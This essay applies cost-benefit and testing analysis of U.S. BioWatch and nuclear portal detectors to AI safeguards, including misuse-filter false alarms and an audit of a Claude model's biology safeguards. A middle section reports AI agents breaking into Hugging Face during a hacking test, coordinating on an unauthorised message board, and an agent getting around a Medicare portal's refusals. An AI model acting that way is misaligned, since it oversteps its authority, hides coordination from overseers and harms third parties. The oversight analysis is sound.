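The DHS Office of Inspector General's *Biological Threat Detection and Response Challenges Remain for BioWatch* (2021) examined how BioWatch operated, including its links with the people who must respond, and found that it had collectors in only 22 of the 50 states. Axios' *DHS IG finds holes in U.S. bioterrorism detection system* (2021) quoted the report's warning that the shortcomings could lead to "significant loss of human life".

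The number of states covered is a poor measure of protection, since many of the people an attacker might target live in a few large cities. A network in 22 states could be sensible if DHS had chosen them by comparing risks, but the program had not reassessed which places needed coverage. It also had not updated its list of agents after a 2017 threat assessment, so it tested for only six of the 14 biological agents known to be threats. Releasing any of the other eight would not trigger an alarm, however sensitive the collectors were.

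The inspector general counted 906 samples missed because collectors had lost power, in some cases because they were unplugged, according to WaterISAC, a security information service for water utilities. Another 13 samples were lost to vandalism, tampering or theft. With about 600 collectors each taking one sample a day, the network should produce about 219,000 samples a year, so the 906 missed samples would be 0.4% of that total even if they all occurred in a single year. Random outages on that scale hardly matter, but a collector that lost power every weekend, or that someone tampered with on purpose, would leave a much larger gap.

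Defense Daily's *DHS IG Identifies Shortcomings In DHS Bio-Threat Detection Program* reported that BioWatch no longer held routine large-scale exercises in the places where it had collectors. DHS had run training exercises in earlier years, but GAO found that the summaries did not record how long the responses took. On some subjects, more than half of the local programs said they still needed guidance on how to respond. The DHS inspector general recommended routine full-scale exercises, with reports available to everyone involved.

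The obstacles that stopped DHS from testing the whole detector don't apply to an exercise. Nobody has to release anthrax, because the exercise can begin with a written notice of a positive result. If 20 cities each ran an exercise, DHS could learn how many hours pass between a BAR and the first dose of medicine, and how much this varies. Modellers could then estimate how much a faster detector would help instead of assuming it.

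### False alarms in an AI filter

AI developers have published false-alarm rates that are very low by BioWatch's standards, and they handle far more traffic. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes misuse filters aimed at dangers such as chemical weapons. In a test on real traffic, the filters raised the share of requests refused by 0.38 percentage points, an increase that was not statistically significant in that sample. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) gives a refusal rate of 0.05% for a later version.

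Suppose a service handles 10 million requests a day, and 10 of them come from people seriously trying to make a weapon. A filter that stops 95% of dangerous requests would block 9.5 of those 10 on average. With a false-alarm rate of 0.05%, it would also block about 5,000 harmless requests, so about one in 530 blocked requests would be dangerous. With a false-alarm rate of 0.38%, about one in 4,000 would be.

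Whether false alarms matter depends on what follows an alarm. If the filter only withholds one answer, a student loses a few minutes to a false alarm, and the developer can tolerate thousands of them. If a person must spend five minutes reading the conversation after each alarm, 5,000 alarms a day take about 417 hours, or the full working day of 52 people. If each alarm closes an account, more than 500 innocent users will lose their accounts for every dangerous one.

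Like the ports, a developer can run a first check that takes little compute on everything, and a better check on whatever the first one flags. The 2026 version works this way. As with the two BioWatch assays, the second check must be good at recognising the harmless requests that the first wrongly flags. A developer can also review an account only after it has set off several alarms, though an attacker could stay under the limit by spreading requests across many accounts.

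A false alarm rate averaged over all traffic can also hide which users are most affected. If one request in 1,000 concerns microbiology, and every false alarm falls on those requests, an average rate of 0.05% means the filter blocks half of all microbiology requests. Developers should report the rate for biologists and chemists separately, since they are the most likely to give up on the service or demand an exemption from the filter.

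### The attack on Hugging Face

Between July 11 and 13, 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a test of hacking skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16. On July 20, OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out, and it moved to contain them, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

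The victim gave the first public signal, three days after the attack ended. The developer took four more days to conclude that the attackers were its own. OpenAI later paused some of its training for two weeks while it strengthened its controls. These steps may have prevented further attacks, but they came too late to stop this one.

The first message between the agents was an earlier sign that something had gone wrong, because they were supposed to be isolated from one another. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 of the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 had joined the attack.

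If AI agents have no permitted way to communicate, an alarm on any message between them would avoid most of the base-rate problem. Harmless messages should be almost as rare as harmful ones, so nearly every alarm would deserve attention. The nearest comparison at a port would be an alarm on a gate that nobody is supposed to open. A filter for dangerous requests, by contrast, has to separate a few bad requests from millions of similar harmless ones. This kind of alarm works only for behaviour that is never legitimate, so a developer that lets its agents cooperate would have to judge the content of their messages instead.

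### Eighty-eight days to close a portal

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI searched its records for other cases in which its models had misbehaved. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the search turned up activity on several Australian government websites. In June, an agent researching public spending on medicine had entered a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. When the portal refused some of its requests, the agent found a way around the refusals.

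Documents tabled in the Australian parliament show how long each step took. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* lists the steps in order, with times in Australian eastern time.

| Step | Date completed | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| The agent enters the portal | June 19, about 4 to 5 a.m. | |
| OpenAI's security team records the access | By August 12 | Up to 54 days |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | September 10, 2:42 a.m. | At least 29 days |
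| The agency's staff find the email | September 11, 2:12 p.m. | 1.5 days |
| The agency takes the portal offline | September 15, 6 p.m. | 4 days |

The whole sequence took about 88 days. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's figure of 84 days covers only the time until the email, counted from June 18, the date in California when the agent entered the portal.

The longest delay came before OpenAI knew that anything had happened. Its search covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", so even a method that wrongly flagged only one run in a million would have produced 1,000 false leads per billion runs. OpenAI began the search only after the July attack. A monitor that stopped an agent when it tried to get around a refusal might have prevented the access altogether. OpenAI still had an advantage over BioWatch because it had kept records of old runs and could search them once it knew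 what to look for, whereas BioWatch cannot go back and sample last month's air.

OpenAI explained the next delay by saying it wanted to complete its investigation and then give the agencies a detailed account, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a blog post that cites the company's statement. The company also said it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Its wish for accuracy was reasonable, since agencies would soon ignore a developer that warned them about every lead. But Services Australia took the portal offline on the day it confirmed the weakness itself, within four days of reading the email. A one-paragraph warning in August would have let it do this four weeks earlier.

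The agency's handling accounted for about 6% of the total delay. OpenAI had written to an address where members of the public report security problems, and staff checked it once a day. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports that the minister responsible, Katy Gallagher, said the inbox could receive hoaxes. Staff there have the same problem as a city official with a BAR. If most messages are hoaxes, a true report that an AI agent has broken into a government server will not look urgent. The agency at first rated the incident's impact as low.

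That rating may well have been right, since OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records and the government called the impact relatively minor. But nobody in Australia could have known this in June, and the weakness stayed open for another three months to anyone else who found it.

On September 16, six days after the email, OpenAI published a framework for reporting misbehaviour by its models, along with six reports that did not include the Medicare case. According to Tom's Hardware, cases affecting third parties go on a "Slow Track", under which OpenAI intends to publish an initial notice as soon as possible. Delaying publication until the owner has fixed the weakness makes sense, because an announcement could help other attackers. But the developer should still tell the owner promptly, since the owner is often the only one able to fix it. A framework should set separate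 deadlines for private notice and publication, with the private notice due within a day or so of the developer's first credible evidence.

Developers and governments can also rehearse their response to warnings. A developer could send a warning labelled as practice to the agencies whose websites its agents visit most, and record how long each takes to reply. In Australia, this would have shown within a day and a half that warnings went to an inbox nobody watched overnight.

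## Deciding whether to buy, keep or cancel a safeguard

Congress and DHS had to decide how much to spend on detectors without knowing how often terrorists would attack or how many attacks the detectors would stop, though they had a better idea of what the detectors would cost. In September 2008 GAO estimated that one ASP would cost about $822,000 over its lifetime, including installation, compared with about $308,000 for a PVT monitor. DHS's plan to use a mix of the two would have cost about $2 billion. BioWatch Gen-2 cost an average of nearly $87 million a year in 2011 and 2012, and DHS expected Gen-3 to cost $5.8 billion through 2028.

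A new detector can be worth buying because it saves money or because it makes people safer. *Cost-Benefit Analysis*, a chapter of the National Academies' 2009 interim report on the ASP, concluded from DHS's own preliminary figures that the savings from faster inspections would not cover the ASP's higher price. The case for the ASP therefore depended on its security benefits, which nobody could measure directly.

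### The attack rate that would justify the cost

The benefit a safeguard brings in an average year is the number of attacks per year, multiplied by the loss from each attack, multiplied by the share of that loss the safeguard averts. The safeguard pays for itself if this benefit is at least equal to its annual cost. Rearranging gives the lowest attack rate at which it is worth having:

*break-even attack rate = annual cost / (loss per attack × share averted)*

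For BioWatch, the share averted is the probability that the network detects an attack multiplied by the share of the harm that an early warning prevents. If the network detects half of attacks and a warning prevents 40% of the harm, the share averted is 20%. If it detects only 5% of attacks, the share averted is 2%.

Suppose an attack causes a loss of $10 billion, including a dollar value for each death. BioWatch costs $87 million a year. If it averts 20% of the loss, it breaks even with one attack every 23 years, but if it averts only 2%, it needs one about every two years to break even.

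| Loss per attack | Break-even rate, 20% averted | Break-even rate, 2% averted |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | One attack in 2.3 years | Four attacks a year |
| $10 billion | One in 23 years | One in 2.3 years |
| $100 billion | One in 230 years | One in 23 years |

Officials cannot say how often attacks will happen, but they may be able to judge whether the rate is likely to be higher than the threshold the formula gives.

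The absence of attacks since 2003 gives a little evidence about how often to expect them. If attacks came once every 23 years on average, the chance of seeing none in the 23 years to 2026 would be about 37%. If they came once every 2.3 years, it would be about one in 20,000. So if an attack would cost $10 billion and BioWatch would avert only 2% of the loss, the program's cost is very hard to justify, unless attacks are about to become much more common or BioWatch has itself discouraged them. If it would avert 20%, the cost is defensible. DHS could have learned from chamber tests and response exercises which of these percentages was closer to the truth.

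### The 95% that nobody had measured

In March 2006 GAO advised DHS to analyse the costs and benefits of ASPs before buying any. The nuclear detection office completed its analysis that June. According to GAO, the office assumed that ASPs would correctly identify highly enriched uranium 95% of the time, even though it already had results from testing the suppliers' prototypes in Nevada the year before.

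| Material | Correct identification by the three winning suppliers' monitors |
|---|---|
| Assumption in the analysis, bare or masked uranium | 95% |
| Bare uranium, 2005 tests | 70% to 88% |
| Masked uranium, 2005 tests | 53%, 45% and 17% |

The office's officials said the monitors would eventually reach 95%, but did not say when or how. A buyer of equipment still in development has to forecast its performance, but the office should also have shown the result for the measured performance. If the existing equipment identifies 30% of masked uranium, an ASP that identifies 95% adds 65 percentage points and one that identifies 53% adds 23, so the attack rate needed to justify the second is nearly three times as high.

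The office also overstated the price of the alternative. It assumed that a PVT monitor cost about $131,000, when the contract price was about $55,000. The ASP cost about $377,000, so this assumption reduced the apparent difference in purchase price from $322,000 to $246,000. The office estimated the PVT monitor's performance from 2004 data that the test officials had called unreliable for that purpose, and it left out the side-by-side tests of the two monitors, as GAO had reported in October 2006.

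The office had estimated that both kinds of monitor would cost about $1 billion in total. In July 2006, a month after the office finished the analysis, DHS announced contracts for up to $1.2 billion of ASPs alone. DHS neither accepted nor rejected GAO's recommendations, and maintained that the analysis was a solid basis for the purchase.

### A better analysis with the cheapest option missing

By 2010 the office had drafted a new analysis that included security benefits and a break-even calculation. The National Research Council committee that reviewed it thought the office had accounted for costs reasonably, but advised DHS not to base a decision on the results.

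One fault was that the office scored each monitor by averaging all its test runs for a given source, whatever the shielding. The score therefore depended on how many runs the testers had done at each thickness of shielding. In the committee's hypothetical example, a monitor scores 65% if the office averages the runs and 71% if it averages the results for each thickness. Neither score is much use to a buyer. The committee preferred to say that the new monitor could identify the same source through 8 more centimetres of iron.

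The office also gave plutonium a weight of zero because both monitors identified it equally well. This exaggerated the ASP's advantage. If 95% of smuggled weapons contained plutonium, a monitor that was better only at identifying uranium would be an improvement for only 5% of them. In the break-even calculation, the office varied only the probability of an attempt, although it was also unsure how much damage an attack would do. The committee suggested repeating the calculation for several attacks, such as a dirty bomb in Detroit and a foreign military weapon in New York.

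The most expensive omission was probably an improved handheld device. The office had dismissed handheld devices as unsuitable for searching containers from outside. But when Sandia ran readings from existing devices through better software that DHS already owned, the devices identified materials far more accurately, in some cases better than the ASP. A handheld device cost about $27,000 over ten years. By the office's figures, a PVT monitor and a handheld device together cost about $640,000 over that period, while an ASP and a handheld device cost more than $1.2 million.

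With the improved device, an officer still had to find the right spot on the container, and somebody had to turn the software into a product that worked at a port. The committee thought that developing the product would be neither costly nor slow, and that the device might be the best choice. An analyst who left the improved device out of a break-even calculation would miss that possibility. Even if the ASP was worth its price compared with the old handheld device, it might have been a bad purchase, because most of the improvement was available for much less.

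### The case for paying before the evidence is in

Defenders of these programs can point to the urgency officials felt after the 2001 attacks. Waiting for proof also carries risk. If officials in 2003 had believed there was a 10% chance of a $10 billion attack in the next year, a network that averted 20% of the loss would have been worth an expected $200 million in that year alone.

Urgency is a better reason to buy a safeguard than to keep funding it in its tenth year. Urgency was also part of the case for Gen-3. Officials told GAO that the administration had wanted better detectors as quickly as possible since the 2001 attacks. DHS approved Gen-3 in October 2009, eight years after the attacks, but still rushed the paperwork.

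Another argument is that society may reasonably pay more than the expected loss to avoid a disaster, as a homeowner does when buying fire insurance. Suppose the public would pay $3 to avoid an expected loss of $1. If BioWatch averted 20% of the loss from a $10 billion attack, it would break even with one attack every 69 years instead of every 23. If it averted 2%, it would break even with one every seven years instead of about every two. This is a fair reason to accept a lower attack rate. But nobody knew what share of the loss BioWatch would avert, whereas a homeowner knows what the policy pays after a fire. A buyer willing to pay extra for protection has more reason to find out how much it provides.

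Deterrence is harder to assess. A discouraged attack causes no loss, so even a weak detector could be valuable. If BioWatch averted only 2% of the loss from attacks that took place but discouraged one planned attack in ten, it would avert about 12% of the total loss. It would then break even if one attack were planned about every 14 years.

The National Research Council committee found no widely accepted way to measure deterrence. It thought that a smuggler with a valuable weapon would want to be confident of success, so uncertainty about a detector's abilities could discourage them. It also pointed out that such a smuggler might be satisfied with setting off the weapon at the port, in which case the detector would not deter them. Smugglers may also switch to an unguarded route, which reduces the value of deterrence to the country as a whole.

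*Is Better Nuclear Weapon Detection Capability Justified?* (Bakir and von Winterfeldt, 2011) showed how much a decision can depend on an assumption about deterrence. DHS partly funded the research, which compared five ways of equipping the ports, including doing nothing more. It used a decision tree, which multiplies the probabilities along each chain of events, from an attempt to smuggle a weapon to its explosion, and adds up the expected cost of each option. With the central estimates, the best choice was PVT monitors for primary inspection and ASPs for secondary inspection.

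The analysis assumed that new PVT monitors alone would deter 10% of attempts and that combining them with ASPs would deter 15%, while acknowledging that the real figures could not be estimated. Its estimates imply that adding the ASPs would cut the chance of a smuggled nuclear weapon exploding within ten years from about 0.53% to 0.49%. Almost two-thirds of that reduction comes from the assumed five-point increase in deterrence.

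The ASPs would add about $1 billion to the cost. Leaving aside dirty bombs and false alarms, they would be worth buying if a nuclear explosion cost at least $2.2 trillion. Without the extra deterrence, that threshold would rise to about $5.9 trillion. Bakir and von Winterfeldt stressed that the best option depended on the assumed probabilities. They also found that if ASPs did not improve detection, their savings on false alarms might not justify buying them in large numbers.

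Defenders also argue that it is unfair to demand proof from tests that the law forbids, such as releasing live agents over a city. This is a good reason not to require a perfect test, but it does not help officials choose between Gen-2 and Gen-3. The restriction applied to both detectors, and DHS was proposing to spend four times as much each year on Gen-3 as on Gen-2.

Critics of the programs point out that the money has other uses, so a safeguard that passes the break-even test may still be a poor choice if it would avert more harm elsewhere. If BioWatch averts 20% of the loss from an attack, and spending $87 million a year on distributing medicine would avert 30%, the city should pay for the medicine first. National Academies panels gave similar advice about both programs. The 2011 evaluation of BioWatch said that DHS should compare improved surveillance with other investments that serve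 the same goals. It also said that DHS should not extend the network to more cities or agents without understanding how much illness and death that would prevent beyond what doctors would prevent by recognising early cases.

The panel on the ASP wanted DHS to consider its portal monitors together with its other defences against nuclear smuggling, such as X-ray machines. If a better monitor forces a smuggler to add so much iron shielding that the X-ray image looks suspicious, the two together may be worth more than either alone. Where DHS had no numbers, the panel asked for a convincing written argument rather than made-up ones. This is good advice, provided DHS also states what evidence would refute the argument.

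### Who could say no

DHS attached no conditions to its 2003 decision on BioWatch. The 80-day schedule left no time for a serious evaluation, and acting fast was defensible, but nobody set a deadline for showing that the network was worth keeping. Congress could have funded it for three years and required a test of the complete detector before funding a fourth.

DHS leaders waived one of the department's own conditions for buying Gen-3. The program had to compare at least three workable options, besides leaving things as they were, on cost, benefit and risk. GAO found that the program office compared only two, one of which (collecting the existing filters every eight hours) could not meet the department's six-hour target. The office did not analyze benefits. Three other required documents, including a full estimate of the lifetime cost, were missing when the deputy secretary approved the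 purchase.

The office gave the cost per analysis, which made Gen-3 look cheap. GAO calculated from later figures that one Gen-3 analysis would cost $54 and one Gen-2 analysis $400. But DHS planned to buy almost four times as many detectors for Gen-3 and run each one eight times a day.

| | Gen-2 | Gen-3 (planned) |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per analysis | $400 | $54 |
| Cost per year | $86.6 million | $363.6 million |
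| Detectors | 594 | 2,322 |
| Share of the U.S. population covered | 21% | 33% |

Gen-3 would have cost $277 million a year more than Gen-2. If Gen-2 averts 20% of the loss from a $10 billion attack, it pays for itself when such attacks occur once every 23 years. At that rate, Gen-3 would have to avert about 84% of the loss to justify its extra cost. If attacks occurred once every five years, it would have to avert only about 34%.

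The price was also uncertain. At the time of the 2009 approval, DHS estimated it at $2.1 billion, with no allowance for risk. In 2011 it estimated an 80% chance that Gen-3 would cost $5.8 billion or less, and a 28% chance that it would cost $3.8 billion or less. The later estimates covered eight more years, to 2028, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but officials told GAO that most of the increase came from including risk.

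Congress kept more control over the ASP. The appropriations act for fiscal year 2007 barred full-scale purchase until the Secretary certified the monitor, and Congress repeated the requirement the next year, according to the National Research Council's *Evaluating Testing, Costs, and Benefits of Advanced Spectroscopic Portals for Screening Cargo* (2009). The Secretary had to certify the monitor separately for primary and secondary inspection. In February 2010, after the tests, the Secretary gave up on the ASP for primary inspection because it did not meet the department's criteria.

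This condition had two weaknesses. DHS itself decided what the monitor had to achieve, and the certificate covered only effectiveness. The National Academies committee warned that an ASP could meet every criterion without DHS knowing whether its benefits outweighed its costs. In its interim report, the National Research Council advised DHS to buy no more ASPs until the cost-benefit analysis favoured them, and suggested that it could meanwhile install the ones it already owned at several ports and learn from them. The condition still served its main purpose, because it required evidence before purchase and named a person who had to vouch for that evidence.

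DHS cancelled the ASP in 2011 and Gen-3 in 2014, before it had bought either in large numbers. When GAO examined Gen-3 in 2012, DHS had yet to spend about $5.7 billion of the program's $5.8 billion cost. GAO wanted DHS to reconsider whether it needed Gen-3 before going further. DHS agreed to compare the alternatives again but wanted to invite bids for the next tests at the same time. Inviting bids costs little, but it gives companies and officials another reason to expect a purchase.

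In both cancellations, DHS was right to consider only the money it had not yet spent, because cancelling could not recover the rest. The same reasoning applies to keeping an old system. BioWatch Gen-2 is already bought, but Congress decides every year whether to keep funding it and could make part of that funding depend on a test.

### BD21 and RAPTER

After Gen-3, DHS tried to replace BioWatch with BD21. As with Gen-3, the department wanted a faster detector and faced false alarms from harmless material in the air, and BD21 has so far not replaced Gen-2 either. But GAO was able to examine BD21's problems before DHS had bought thousands of sensors, which is the best time to find them.

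Unlike the ASP, which was an attempt to buy a new ability, DHS's continuing effort to replace its portal monitors, now known as RAPTER, is needed partly because monitors wear out. DHS also set a goal for innocent alarms, which the new monitors missed, whereas BioWatch had no performance requirement. But DHS should have settled CBP's objections to the list of threats before inviting companies to build anything.

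### When another test is worth paying for

More evidence is useful only if some plausible result would change the decision. Suppose officials think BioWatch averts either 20% or 2% of a $10 billion loss and consider the two equally likely. The table shows BioWatch's benefit minus its cost in an average year.

| Attack rate | If 20% averted | If 2% averted | Best decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in 100 years | −$67 million | −$85 million | Cancel, whatever a test shows |
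| One in 15 years | +$46 million | −$74 million | Depends on the test |
| One in 2 years | +$913 million | +$13 million | Keep, whatever a test shows |

If there is one attack every 15 years, officials without a test should cancel, because the two results average to a loss of $14 million a year. A test that reliably distinguished the two cases would let them keep the network if it averted 20% and cancel it otherwise. They would gain $46 million a year half the time and nothing the other half, so the test would be worth about $23 million a year. DHS expected the remaining Gen-3 tests to take three years and cost $89 million. At that price, the test would pay for itself in about four years. A real test would be worth less because it would leave some doubt.

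A test of BioWatch matters if the attack rate lies between the two break-even rates, one attack every 2.3 years and one every 23 years. If an attack would cost $100 billion, the range is one every 23 years to one every 230 years, and nobody can rule out any of those rates. The test is therefore most valuable to officials who believe that attacks would be very destructive and fairly rare, which is roughly what the program's supporters have always said.

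Officials can use the same reasoning to decide when to stop testing. If an ASP would cost more than the harm it averted even with the best possible test result, DHS should cancel the ASP without running the test. DHS should also ask whether a cheaper test would be enough to make the decision. Running old readings through new software cost almost nothing compared with another season of testing in Nevada, and it changed the comparison between the ASP and the handheld device.

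### Conditions on training and releasing AI models

An AI developer can add a safeguard to a model, or it can decline to train or release the model. DHS had no such choice, since smuggling remains a threat when a detector is cancelled. Holding back a dangerous model removes that source of harm, at least until somebody else builds a similar model.

The developer's break-even calculation also differs from the public's. Suppose that releasing a model with unfinished safeguards carries a 0.1% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, and that another month of work would halve that chance. The month is worth $500 million to the public. If the delay costs the developer $300 million in lost sales, waiting is the right choice. But if the developer expects to bear only a tenth of the damage, through lawsuits and lost customers, the month is worth only $50 million to it, so it will prefer to release. This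 is a reason to have conditions that someone outside the company can enforce, as Congress could with the ASP.

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, used to include a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic removed that pledge in version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

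The argument for the change is that if one company pauses, its customers might just move to a less careful rival, much as a smuggler switches to an unguarded route. This can be correct. In the example above, a month's delay would avert much less than $500 million if a rival would release an equally dangerous model within days. But the old pledge depended on the state of the company's safeguards, which it can test, while the new position also depends on how close its rivals are. In a close race nobody has a significant lead, so the reason to pause disappears when commercial pressure to cut corners is greatest. A condition that bound all the leading developers would answer the argument about rivals and still tie pauses to evidence.

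In September 2026 OpenAI proposed that developers prepare safety cases before training the most capable models. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. This timing makes sense because a model can do harm before release, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face during a test.

The model does not exist yet, so its developer must predict what it will be able to do and how well the safeguards will work on it, much as the nuclear detection office predicted that the ASP would reach 95%. The developer should therefore label each figure in the safety case as measured on an earlier model or assumed for the new one, and show whether the argument still holds if the new model is much more capable than expected. It can also commit to testing the model at stated points during training, and to stopping if a result contradicts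 the safety case. The proposal's value will depend largely on who judges the safety case. If the developer approves its own, it could waive the condition, as DHS's leaders did for Gen-3.

OpenAI later shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within what it was authorised to do (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). This resembles the cancellation of the ASP, because OpenAI ran tests that its model could fail and accepted the failure despite the money it had spent. But OpenAI could reverse the decision at any time, whereas DHS needed the Secretary's certificate to buy the ASP in quantity. Shelving a release also does not prevent staff from using the model inside the company, so internal use needs a condition too if the model exceeds its authority.

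Before testing safeguards again, a developer can ask how the results could affect its decision to release a model. Suppose it has promised to release the model only if the safeguards stop at least 90% of skilled attackers. If the safeguards stop 10 of 20 testers, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate is 27% to 73%. More testing of the same safeguards is very unlikely to raise the estimate to 90%, so the developer should improve them before testing again. If they stop 18 of 20, the interval is 68% to 99%, and testing with another hundred people could settle the question. If the developer would release the model regardless of the results, more testing might still help engineers repair the safeguards, but it would not affect the release.

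## The auditors' checklist applied to one AI safeguard

GAO judged DHS's testing of Gen-3 against a standard list of eight practices for developmental testing, the stage at which engineers can still change a design cheaply. To develop the list, GAO held a one-day meeting on June 4, 2013, with 12 experts from universities, industry and government, whom it chose with help from the National Academies. GAO interviewed the experts before the meeting and had them vote on and rank the practices afterwards. It published the complete list in March 2015, in an audit of DHS's research on radiation detectors, and applied it to BioWatch that October.

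The experts wrote the list for binary threat detectors, which signal whether a threat is present but not how serious it is. Both a portal monitor and an AI filter that either blocks a request or lets it through fit that description.

### The eight practices and Gen-3's scores

| Practice | Purpose | Gen-3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Match accountability and involvement to the risk accepted | A buyer that accepts a large technical risk takes part in development and does not leave every problem to the supplier. | Partly met |
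| 2. Put users on the design and testing teams | People who will operate the detector or act on its results can spot what would make it hard to use. | Not met |
| 3. Take a systems engineering view | Testers settle in advance which parts of the system each test covers. | Partly met |
| 4. Use statistical experimental design | Testers plan their runs so that the results answer a stated question with a known uncertainty. | Partly met |
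| 5. Measure performance with established methods | Standard procedures and objective measures let other people interpret the results. | Partly met |
| 6. Test for resilience | Testers look for weaknesses early, in varied conditions, because late repairs cost more. | Partly met |
| 7. Use tests to refine requirements | Testers find out how well the system can perform, so that the buyer asks for neither too much nor too little. | Partly met |
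| 8. Keep improving | Testers use the lessons of each test in the next one, from the laboratory through to daily use. | Fully met, as far as it applied |

GAO gave Gen-3 its "partly" scores for different reasons. Under the first practice, DHS made suppliers demonstrate their machines before it chose any, and it ran the tests in stages so it could stop after each one. But it did no formal risk assessment until the first phase of testing was over. Under the fourth and fifth practices, testers chose concentrations by a statistical method and reported detection rates with confidence intervals, but nobody had connected those rates to the number of lives the machine should save. A three-step scale puts nearly every program in the middle, so GAO's reasons are more useful than its scores.

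The one outright failure was in involving users. BioWatch officials thought they had involved the cities by holding meetings and online briefings, answering questions, and inviting local officials to watch two test events. GAO replied that keeping users informed is different from including them. An official who had tested one Gen-3 candidate, the Next Gen Automated Detection System, described months of training to understand the equipment, and local staff might have objected to needing so much training. DHS had also not written a concept of operations, a document in which the parties agree how they will use a system. In December 2010 the department's under secretary for management warned that the missing detail on coordination was a significant risk to the program.

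The full score for the eighth practice is rather generous. Gen-3 never reached operational testing, so GAO could score only part of the practice. It gave DHS credit for reviewing the lessons learned and for cancelling a machine that had tested badly. During the tests, one supplier repeatedly adjusted its software and the chemistry of its assays, which caused delays and raised costs. DHS concluded that it should set performance criteria and enforce them during testing.

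BioWatch officials also argued that the list did not apply to their tests. They called the tests "characterization testing" and thought that developmental testing was the job of the department's research directorate. GAO used the list anyway, because the practices could have exposed problems early whatever the tests were called. AI developers have several names for their tests, including red-teaming, evaluation and pilot deployment, and an auditor should look at what a test is used to decide rather than its name.

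### The safeguard on Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22, 2026. The executive summary of the accompanying *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026) uses two levels of danger for chemistry and biology, CB-1 for making known weapons and CB-2 for making new ones. Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. In Anthropic's tests, the model differed only modestly from the earlier Claude Mythos 5.1 and still had several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2.

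Anthropic gave Opus 5.5 "the same expanded biological safeguards" as Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, including filters that block some biology requests. Without these safeguards, Opus 5.5 could probably give attackers substantial help. In its June 2026 system card covering Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help attackers with ample resources. If Opus 5.5 is nearly as capable in biology as the later Mythos 5.1, its safeguards are preventing similar help.

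The word "same" is ambiguous because the filter on Fable 5 has changed. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported on August 7 that Anthropic had cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms. Anthropic still barred dual-use work, such as virology and toxicology, which can serve either medicine or weapons. Opus 5.5 came out six weeks later and presumably has the looser filter, but the summary's wording doesn't confirm this.

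The audit below grades the executive summary, together with Anthropic's other public statements and outside accounts of the same safeguards. The full card goes into more detail, so a gap in the summary does not prove that Anthropic skipped the work or kept the result to itself. Three labels keep these possibilities apart:

- "Not shown" means that the material audited gives no evidence of the practice.
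- "Not published" would require a search of everything Anthropic has released.
- "Not done" would require a statement, by Anthropic or someone with access to its records, that it had omitted the step.

GAO could use the third label for Gen-3 because its staff had read the test plans and interviewed the testers. Its scores therefore describe what DHS did. The scores below cover only what Anthropic has shown, so the two sets of scores shouldn't be used to rank the programs.

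### Who accepts the risk and who has a say

Anthropic appears to match its safeguards to the danger of each model. It reports on its website that Claude Sonnet 5.5, a later model in the same family as Opus 5.5, has the protections built for the older Opus 5. Anthropic treats both Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 as CB-1, so the level alone did not determine each model's safeguards.

In the blog post *Claude Opus 5*, thezvi (2026) had raised a similar question in July, asking why Fable needed stronger biology filters if Opus 5 did not. The question is reasonable, since Opus 5 looked marginally better than Mythos 5 at virology. According to the post, Anthropic explained that Opus 5 wasted effort checking its own work and misjudged how much a task required. Those weaknesses limit a model working alone, but they protect the public less if a skilled person can supply the missing judgement, and biological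 safeguards are needed most against skilled attackers.

The first practice is partly shown, but the name of whoever accepts the remaining risk is missing. The government was to buy Gen-3 and would have been blamed for a bad machine, so GAO could ask whether it had been involved enough. Anthropic builds the safeguard, tests it and decides whether it is good enough, while most of the harm from a mistake would fall on people who have no contract with the company. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) states that outside evaluators, including Frontier Design and METR, tested the model before release, but that does not establish whether either of them attacked the biological safeguards.

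The evidence on the second practice concerns what happens after release. Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) reports that organisations whose biological research the safeguards impede can apply to a Life Sciences Verification Program. The August change to Fable 5 also suggests that Anthropic responds when its filter blocks too much. But applying to the program gives researchers no part in deciding what the filter should block or in testing it. DHS offered local officials more than this before Gen-3 was cancelled, and GAO still scored the practice as not met. By the same standard, the evidence does not show that Opus 5.5 meets the second practice.

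### What the biology results cover

Anthropic reports that Opus 5.5 did better than Opus 5 in longer conversations about biological weapons. The meaning of the result depends on whether the filters were on during those conversations, which the summary does not specify.

In an invented example, a filter stops 90% of the dangerous answers that a model would otherwise give, and better training raises the share of dangerous requests that the model itself refuses from 80% to 90%. Testers would see that gain of 10 percentage points with the filter off, but with the filter on they would see the complete safeguard's success rate rise from 98% to 99%. Both tests would show half as many failures, and both results could fairly be reported as "improved", but a reader who mistook 80% and 90% for the complete safeguard's success rates would badly underrate it.

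Anthropic evidently keeps track of the distinction. When it tested Opus 5.5 as an agent, it said it left out the additional safeguards it uses in production. This is the clearest case of "not done" in the summary, and it is legitimate because testing the model alone shows what the other safeguards have to make up for. A similar statement about the biology conversations would have raised the score for the third practice above "not shown".

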